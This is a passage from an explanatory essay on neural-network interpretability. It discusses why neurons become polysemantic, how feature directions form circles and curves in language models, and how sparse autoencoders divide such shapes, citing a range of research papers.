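With 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024, and 4 in a layer of 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate. The derivation is not a proof, because it ignores features that lose a same-sign collision and settle on another neuron, where they can collide again. Lecomte and colleagues also have no complete theory of how the three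 forces interact.

Few practical networks use an L1 penalty on activations. In most, the privileged basis comes from elsewhere, such as the activation function. Lecomte and colleagues chose the penalty because it makes incidental polysemanticity easy to study, and their 2024 paper identifies noise in the neurons' activity as a second cause. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, mention a related hypothesis about dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off. Dropout can lead to redundant copies of a feature on several neurons, which leaves fewer neurons free to represent a single feature each.

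A commenter on the preliminary report raised a more serious objection. Because no training input contains two features, a shared neuron never causes an error. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features sometimes occurred together, and would probably fall to zero if they did so often enough and training ran long enough. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. They agreed that someone should test this.

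The reply is plausible for sparse features. If two independent features are each active 5 percent of the time, they occur together on only one input in 400. The 2024 post on polysemanticity argues that regularization or noise in the gradients can overwhelm such a weak incentive to separate them. The L1 penalty also makes an existing pair stable. Turning one of the two directions by a small angle θ towards an unused neuron reduces the error on shared inputs in proportion to θ² but increases the penalty in proportion to θ, so for small angles the added penalty outweighs the reduction in error. This explains why a pair would survive in a network with the penalty, but not how many pairs would form if features occurred together from the start, or what happens in networks without the penalty.

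Whether a surviving pair counts as superposition depends on the definition. The two directions overlap and a ReLU readout recovers both features, so the pair meets both clauses of the definition by Prieto and colleagues, if we extend it to layers with spare width. It doesn't meet the short definition, "more features than dimensions". Superposition in the first sense can therefore make a neuron polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions for all its features.

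### Same width, different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that the way a network is trained strongly affects how polysemantic its neurons become, even when it has more neurons than features. This suggests that a shortage of neurons is not the only cause of polysemanticity. Their networks had 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to recover 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, from a random projection into 64 dimensions. Jermyn et al. called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its summed responses to the individual features.

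Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. Monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started the biases around −1 and let them drift towards zero until the neurons began to fire. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with slightly lower loss than before.

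This is good evidence that an avoidable solution can be polysemantic, at least in a toy model. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism Lecomte and colleagues propose, because most of the polysemantic neurons responded to most of the features instead of to a colliding pair. Some of them were also useful. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which together adjusted the network's confidence in its output. The method was less reliable on a second task, computing absolute values. More monosemantic networks had lower loss on that task, but reaching them also required a high learning rate or less weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights.

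Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, increased the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They trained networks to evaluate a logical formula that is true if any of its eight clauses is true. Each clause is true when four particular inputs are all true. A network with eight hidden neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy. They then split each neuron into two, divided its input connections between the halves, pruned some small weights to keep the total constant, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4 percent when they kept the inputs of each clause together, and to 88.7 percent when they divided the connections at random.

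Random splitting helps because it makes collisions rarer. Two clauses fully collide on a neuron only if all eight of their inputs connect to it. Halving each neuron's connections makes this about 2⁸ = 256 times less likely for any one neuron. Splitting also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. Accuracy generally improved most with many clauses and few neurons. Features also overlapped less in the wider networks, according to the capacity measure of Scherlis and colleagues, and the reduction in overlap correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy.

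Kong and colleagues see these results as support for the superposition hypothesis, and the trend with load does fit the capacity account. But their main example has eight clauses and eight neurons, so each clause could have had its own neuron, yet the original network had clear weight patterns for only four clauses. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain that, but a training process that leaves features stuck on shared neurons might. The intervention also makes the connections sparser while adding neurons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width.

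### Neurons that only look polysemantic

Researchers usually classify a neuron as polysemantic after looking at the inputs that activate it. That judgment can be wrong, for example when a word has several meanings. A neuron that is active for both "bank loan" and "river bank" seems to combine finance and geography, but it may only respond to the word "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took 407 words with clearly different senses from sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models, activations were more similar when the sentences shared only the word than when they shared only the meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B,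 the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076.

Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the difference between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. The ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2, as expected if the model identifies a word first and its meaning later. Without using the sense labels, they also found GPT-2 neurons that responded reliably to one word. Of these, 67.3 percent barely distinguished the word's senses, and only 0.1 percent distinguished them strongly.

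Part of measured polysemanticity is therefore sensitivity to word form, though how much is less clear. About 57 percent of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form, but Ait Hou and Hwa had deliberately filled the dataset with ambiguous words. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 were no longer classed as polysemantic, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. Even so, most of the flagged neurons need another explanation.

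A unit that responds equally to a word's different senses doesn't necessarily detect that word. Ait Hou and Hwa highlight an SAE latent that responded about equally to both senses of 232 words and was active on 47.5 percent of inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent this broad can't identify which word is present.

The human talent for finding patterns is a second source of error. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) compared the inputs that most strongly activated neurons in the language model BERT with those for random directions in its activation space. They found coherent patterns about equally often in both. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English. In such a collection, a neuron can seem to represent one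 simple concept when it actually encodes something much more complex.

The illusion makes both kinds of label less reliable. If a random direction yields a convincing pattern as often as a neuron does, finding two patterns for one neuron is weak evidence that the network stores two features there. Automated labelling doesn't remove the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can produce latents with interpretability scores close to those from trained models. Failing to find a single meaning for a neuron doesn't establish that it is polysemantic, either. According to the 2024 post on polysemanticity, GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The rest could be polysemantic, or they could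 represent something hard to describe briefly.

### What happens as a layer gets wider

When we know the features, we can distinguish the capacity account from incidental polysemanticity by widening the layer. Sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions should stop once there are as many neurons as features, but incidental sharing has no such cutoff. In the model that Lecomte and colleagues studied, doubling the width only halves the expected number of polysemantic neurons. Reducing that number to one takes 16,384 neurons with 256 features, and would take about 250 billion with a million features.

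Extra width is therefore an impractical way to remove incidental polysemanticity, but changing the training process might work. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a neuron that represents two features, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training further. They hope each copy will then come to represent one of the two features. Neither approach would necessarily help with rotated features in a layer without a privileged basis, where nothing ties features to individual neurons at any width.

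We don't know how many features a trained language model has, so we don't know at what width the capacity account predicts that features should stop sharing neurons. A wider model may also learn features that a narrower one left out, which would increase that width. If polysemanticity declined slowly as models got wider, the cause could be incidental collisions or a continuing shortage of dimensions. This makes it hard to measure how much each cause contributes, and nobody has yet done so for a trained model.

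## What the arrangement of feature directions shows

In trained language models, related features have similar directions, and the days of the week lie in order on a circle. We wouldn't expect this if directions overlapped only because a layer has too little room. In that case, exactly where each direction points shouldn't matter much, as long as they are all well spread out.

### Mendel's argument

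In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel tests whether you understand an activation space by asking whether you could describe it to someone else, in concepts you both grasp, well enough for them to build a working copy. An explanation based on superposition would list perhaps 100 million features, described in words, with the instruction to add up the directions of the features present in each input. The directions could be any nearly perpendicular set. A more careful version would also specify the correlations between features and leave everything else to chance.

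Mendel argues that the copy would fail even if SAEs reconstructed activations perfectly and every latent had a precise description. The right features would be active on each input, but their directions would be wrong, so the copy would contain less information that a model could use. Supplying the SAE's decoder matrix would fix the copy but wouldn't count as an explanation, because nobody understands what the matrix contains.

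His main evidence is the order of the days around the circle, rather than the similarity of their directions. He also points to feature splitting and to UMAP plots, which draw high-dimensional points as a flat map. If the list of features explained everything important, a map of their directions should look random, yet people can explore these maps for hours. He suspects that such structure is common and that researchers found circles first because circles fit in a plane and were already familiar from small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

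Mendel sees three possible outcomes. There may be no general theory, only separate explanations for individual circles and clusters. A theory of how directions are arranged may supplement superposition. One candidate is a tree that links broad features to the narrower ones they split into, though it is hard to see how a tree would produce a circle. Or a new theory may replace superposition altogether, an outcome he gives "quite substantial probability".

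A thought experiment shows how a replacement theory could still explain the success of SAEs. Imagine a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point, and the distance between two points is their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about blue things and near sentences about boats. A clustering method will find meaningful clusters in this space, but they are only a consequence of how the space is organized. SAE latents might similarly be a by-product of how activation space is organized. Mendel concedes that real activation spaces aren't semantic spaces like this one, and that the better SAEs perform, the fewer rival theories remain possible.

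### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe the circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They allow a feature to output several numbers instead of one, and ask when such a feature is more than a collection of simpler ones. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its axes, it separates into two parts that are either statistically independent or a mixture. In a mixture, the two parts are not active together on some inputs, and the distribution over those inputs lies in fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude might be an independent pair, and "breed of dog", with one axis per breed, might be a mixture.

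A circle is neither. Knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, however we turn the axes, so the coordinates aren't independent. No large part of the circle lies on a straight line either. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely the data meet each one. For the days of the week in GPT-2 Small, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, but 47.5 percent of the points fitted into a narrow band around a line. By both measures, the days of the week were less reducible than typical clusters.

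To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They then plotted the activations that each group reconstructed, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The plots showed circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the three circular ones ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues therefore proposed a revised superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sums of many sparse, irreducible features, each of which may occupy a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

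They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 day prompts and 143 of the 144 month prompts, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. For each layer, they fitted a map from the five directions in which the activations varied most to a circle. They moved the point for one day to the position of another, replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token. When they moved the point to arbitrary positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

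In layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane also shifted the preference, by 2.01 units compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the prompts. In layer 6, the SAE's plane still shifted the preference by 2.32 units, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

These are good tests of causal use, at least for this task, but they are weaker evidence about why the circles exist. GPT-2 Small has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, where random guessing among days or months would average 7 and 12. So a model can have a circle of days without being able to do this arithmetic. Engels and colleagues also don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. Perhaps their method missed many, or perhaps there aren't many, which would count against Mendel's suspicion that such structure is everywhere.

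### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation that needs only ordinary one-dimensional features. They kept the autoencoder of the original toy model but replaced its independent synthetic features with words. Each input covers 20 consecutive records of Wikipedia text and marks which of 10,000 common words appear there. The features are therefore known in advance, as in the toy model, but have the correlations of real text.

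"December" and "Christmas" often appear together. If their directions point partly the same way, the presence of "December" raises the readout for "Christmas", usually when it ought to be higher. If the words were independent, as in the toy model, this interference would only be noise. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 percent of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", interference from the other words improved the reconstruction.

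The network could output "Christmas" whenever "December" is present, even if "Christmas" is not. A negative bias and the ReLU remove many of these false positives, but they also weaken the output when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. The circular arrangement also helps, because the contributions of the twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel when all of them are present.

Sharing directions in this way also keeps the weights small. If each of the 10,000 words has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000. If the network projects its input onto the 200 directions along which the text varies most, they add up to only 200. Weight decay should therefore favour the shared arrangement, and Prieto and colleagues found that it did. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding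 weight decay brought them back.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in two dimensions and rose and fell along a third. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and applying PCA directly to the word data gives the same circle. A linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

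If compression causes the circle, it should disappear when the model has more dimensions. A small ReLU network with twelve cyclically correlated features arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in antipodal pairs when it had between six and ten, and in perpendicular directions when it had twelve. In the word model, the months also became nearly perpendicular as the layer widened, but the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered structure for longer.

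This convincingly answers the claim that circles and clusters contradict superposition, because here they appear in a network that stores one-dimensional features in too few dimensions. It is less conclusive about language models. A two-layer transformer also developed clusters and a month circle, but its task was to report which words had already appeared, which is close to the autoencoder's task and unlike predicting the next word. A meaningful position also doesn't guarantee an accurate representation. Words with an R² below 0.3 still landed in sensible clusters, apparently because the network had placed them according to which words they occur with.

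### Shapes that a computation needs

Prieto and colleagues themselves describe an exception, which is that some shapes exist because the network computes with a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, and has to represent its value. They call these value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate that something is there.

One of their networks learned in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another, for 1,000 cities. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so correlations between the inputs couldn't have produced a map. Yet two linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from the network's embeddings with an average R² of 0.98. The network can solve the task by subtracting coordinates, and plotting those coordinates produces the map. A second network learned addition modulo 113 and represented the numbers by sines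 and cosines, which form circles when plotted.

To check that the networks used these quantities, Prieto and colleagues removed different parts of the embeddings and measured test accuracy:

| Part of the embedding kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

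Over 90 percent of the dimensions were thus nearly dispensable.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) gives a much more detailed example from a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict line breaks, so it must track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe can read the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance in these averages. When the researchers replaced the count within those six dimensions, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly.

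The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. The model represents the width on a similar curve, and an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) rotates one curve relative to the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width, which is when the line is about to end. If each quantity had only one dimension, the head could only scale and shift the two numbers before multiplying them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. A single direction would also need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts.

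Correlations like the one between December and Christmas can't be the whole explanation here. Each token has only one character count, so "42 characters" and "43 characters" never occur together, and neither can help reconstruct the other. But limited space still matters. Gurnee and colleagues show that squeezing many points into a few dimensions, while keeping neighbours similar and distant points distinct, produces the same ripples they found in the model. In superposition terms, these ripples are interference. A shape can therefore be useful for a computation and also be partly a result of compression.

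### How SAEs cut up a curve

The same study found ten latents for the character count, each active over its own range. Usually about two were active at a time, and together they reconstructed the curve quite closely. A researcher would therefore list ten features or a single quantity, depending on whether they examined the latents separately or the curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar fragments in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days formed curved shapes, and moving an activation from, say, Wednesday towards Thursday changed the output smoothly. An SAE could capture such a curve with a few latents that span its subspace and are all active along its whole length, or with a separate latent for each stretch. The SAEs they trained used many partly redundant latents with overlapping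 ranges, an intermediate solution that the paper calls dilution. Goodfire, the company where much of the team is based, gives the example of temperature in its summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, with a latent for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

Dilution could explain part of the instability of latents discussed earlier, since there are many ways to divide the same curve among latents. For three known shapes, similarity between decoder directions failed to identify which latents belonged together, while patterns in when the latents were active succeeded. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction, so they may have missed many such shapes. But Bhalla and colleagues mostly started from concepts that vary continuously and wrote prompts that varied little else, which is a good way to find curves but a poor way to estimate how much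 of a model consists of them.

The SAE's design also influences what it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which arrangements of concepts suit which encoder. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the most active latents, which lets it separate concepts by angle. But it keeps the same number for every input, which implicitly builds in the assumption that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. A two-dimensional circle of days and a one-dimensional feature for truth can't both meet that assumption. The lack of circles in one SAE's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

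### Do correlations belong to the hypothesis?

Much of the disagreement depends on what the superposition hypothesis includes. If the hypothesis is only that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions, then Prieto and colleagues have shown that it is compatible with features arranged in circles and clusters. Their experiment refutes the hypothesis if it also includes the claims that overlap is always harmful and that features' positions are otherwise arbitrary. The first reading is fairer to the original work, since Elhage and colleagues already studied correlated pairs of features, though not the more complex correlations found in text. Mendel also allowed for correlations in the more careful version of the explanation he was criticizing.

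Adam Scherlis, the lead author of the earlier paper on capacity, reviewed Mendel's post favourably overall but thought this concession was "giving the entire game away". He objected that a complete table of correlations holds almost the same information as the embeddings, including everything interesting about them. An explanation based on "superposition plus correlations" then already contains the structure it is supposed to explain.

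The objection is right about size, since a table of correlations for 100 million features would have about five million billion entries and be no easier to understand than a decoder matrix. But it doesn't account for the difference between correlations in the data and similarities between directions. Only the similarities determine the arrangement, up to rotation. In the twelve-feature model, the same correlations gave a circle, antipodal pairs or perpendicular directions, depending on the model's width. Getting from the table of correlations to the arrangement therefore requires a theory, which can be wrong.

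A table can also have a short description. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months appear together depends mostly on the interval between them. The 66 pairs of different months then need only six numbers, one for each interval from one month to six. In a table with this symmetry, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word embeddings learn the strongest components. Since months that are close together co-occur more, the strongest wave is the one that completes a single cycle per year, and it gives month number k the coordinates

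(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

up to a common scale. This is a circle in calendar order, and the weaker, faster waves add ripples. The predicted shapes match those in word embeddings and language models well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

So the reply to Scherlis is that correlations can explain an arrangement when a simple regularity underlies them. This looks like Mendel's second outcome, a theory that supplements superposition. Explaining the map of cities or the character count also requires knowing what the network is computing.

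### Telling the two kinds of circle apart

For the months in a language model, both explanations are plausible. Finding the circle doesn't distinguish them, and neither does patching, because a model may learn to compute with a circle that correlations had already produced. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months wouldn't distinguish them either. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics behind their word embeddings, the circle survived, because the months' links to seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to restore the order.

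A better experiment would train language models from scratch on text in which each document's month names are swapped according to a new random permutation. The names would still appear in grammatical places, but the text would lose both the regular intervals between months and their links to the seasons. Half the models would also train on month-addition questions. If these cover every combination of starting month and duration from 1 to 12 equally often, each starting month is paired with each answer equally often, so the pairs give no hint of the calendar. The researchers would have to hold out a few random questions to check that the models had learned to add and hadn't just memorized the answers.

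If a circle appeared in the models that learned to add, and not in those trained on the scrambled text alone, the computation would have produced it. If it appeared only in models trained on ordinary text, including ones that can't add months, correlations would be the better explanation. In ordinary training, correlations might also form the circle first, and the model might learn to use it later. In that case, saved copies from different stages of training should show the circle before the model can answer the questions, and moving a month around the circle should begin to change the answers only later.
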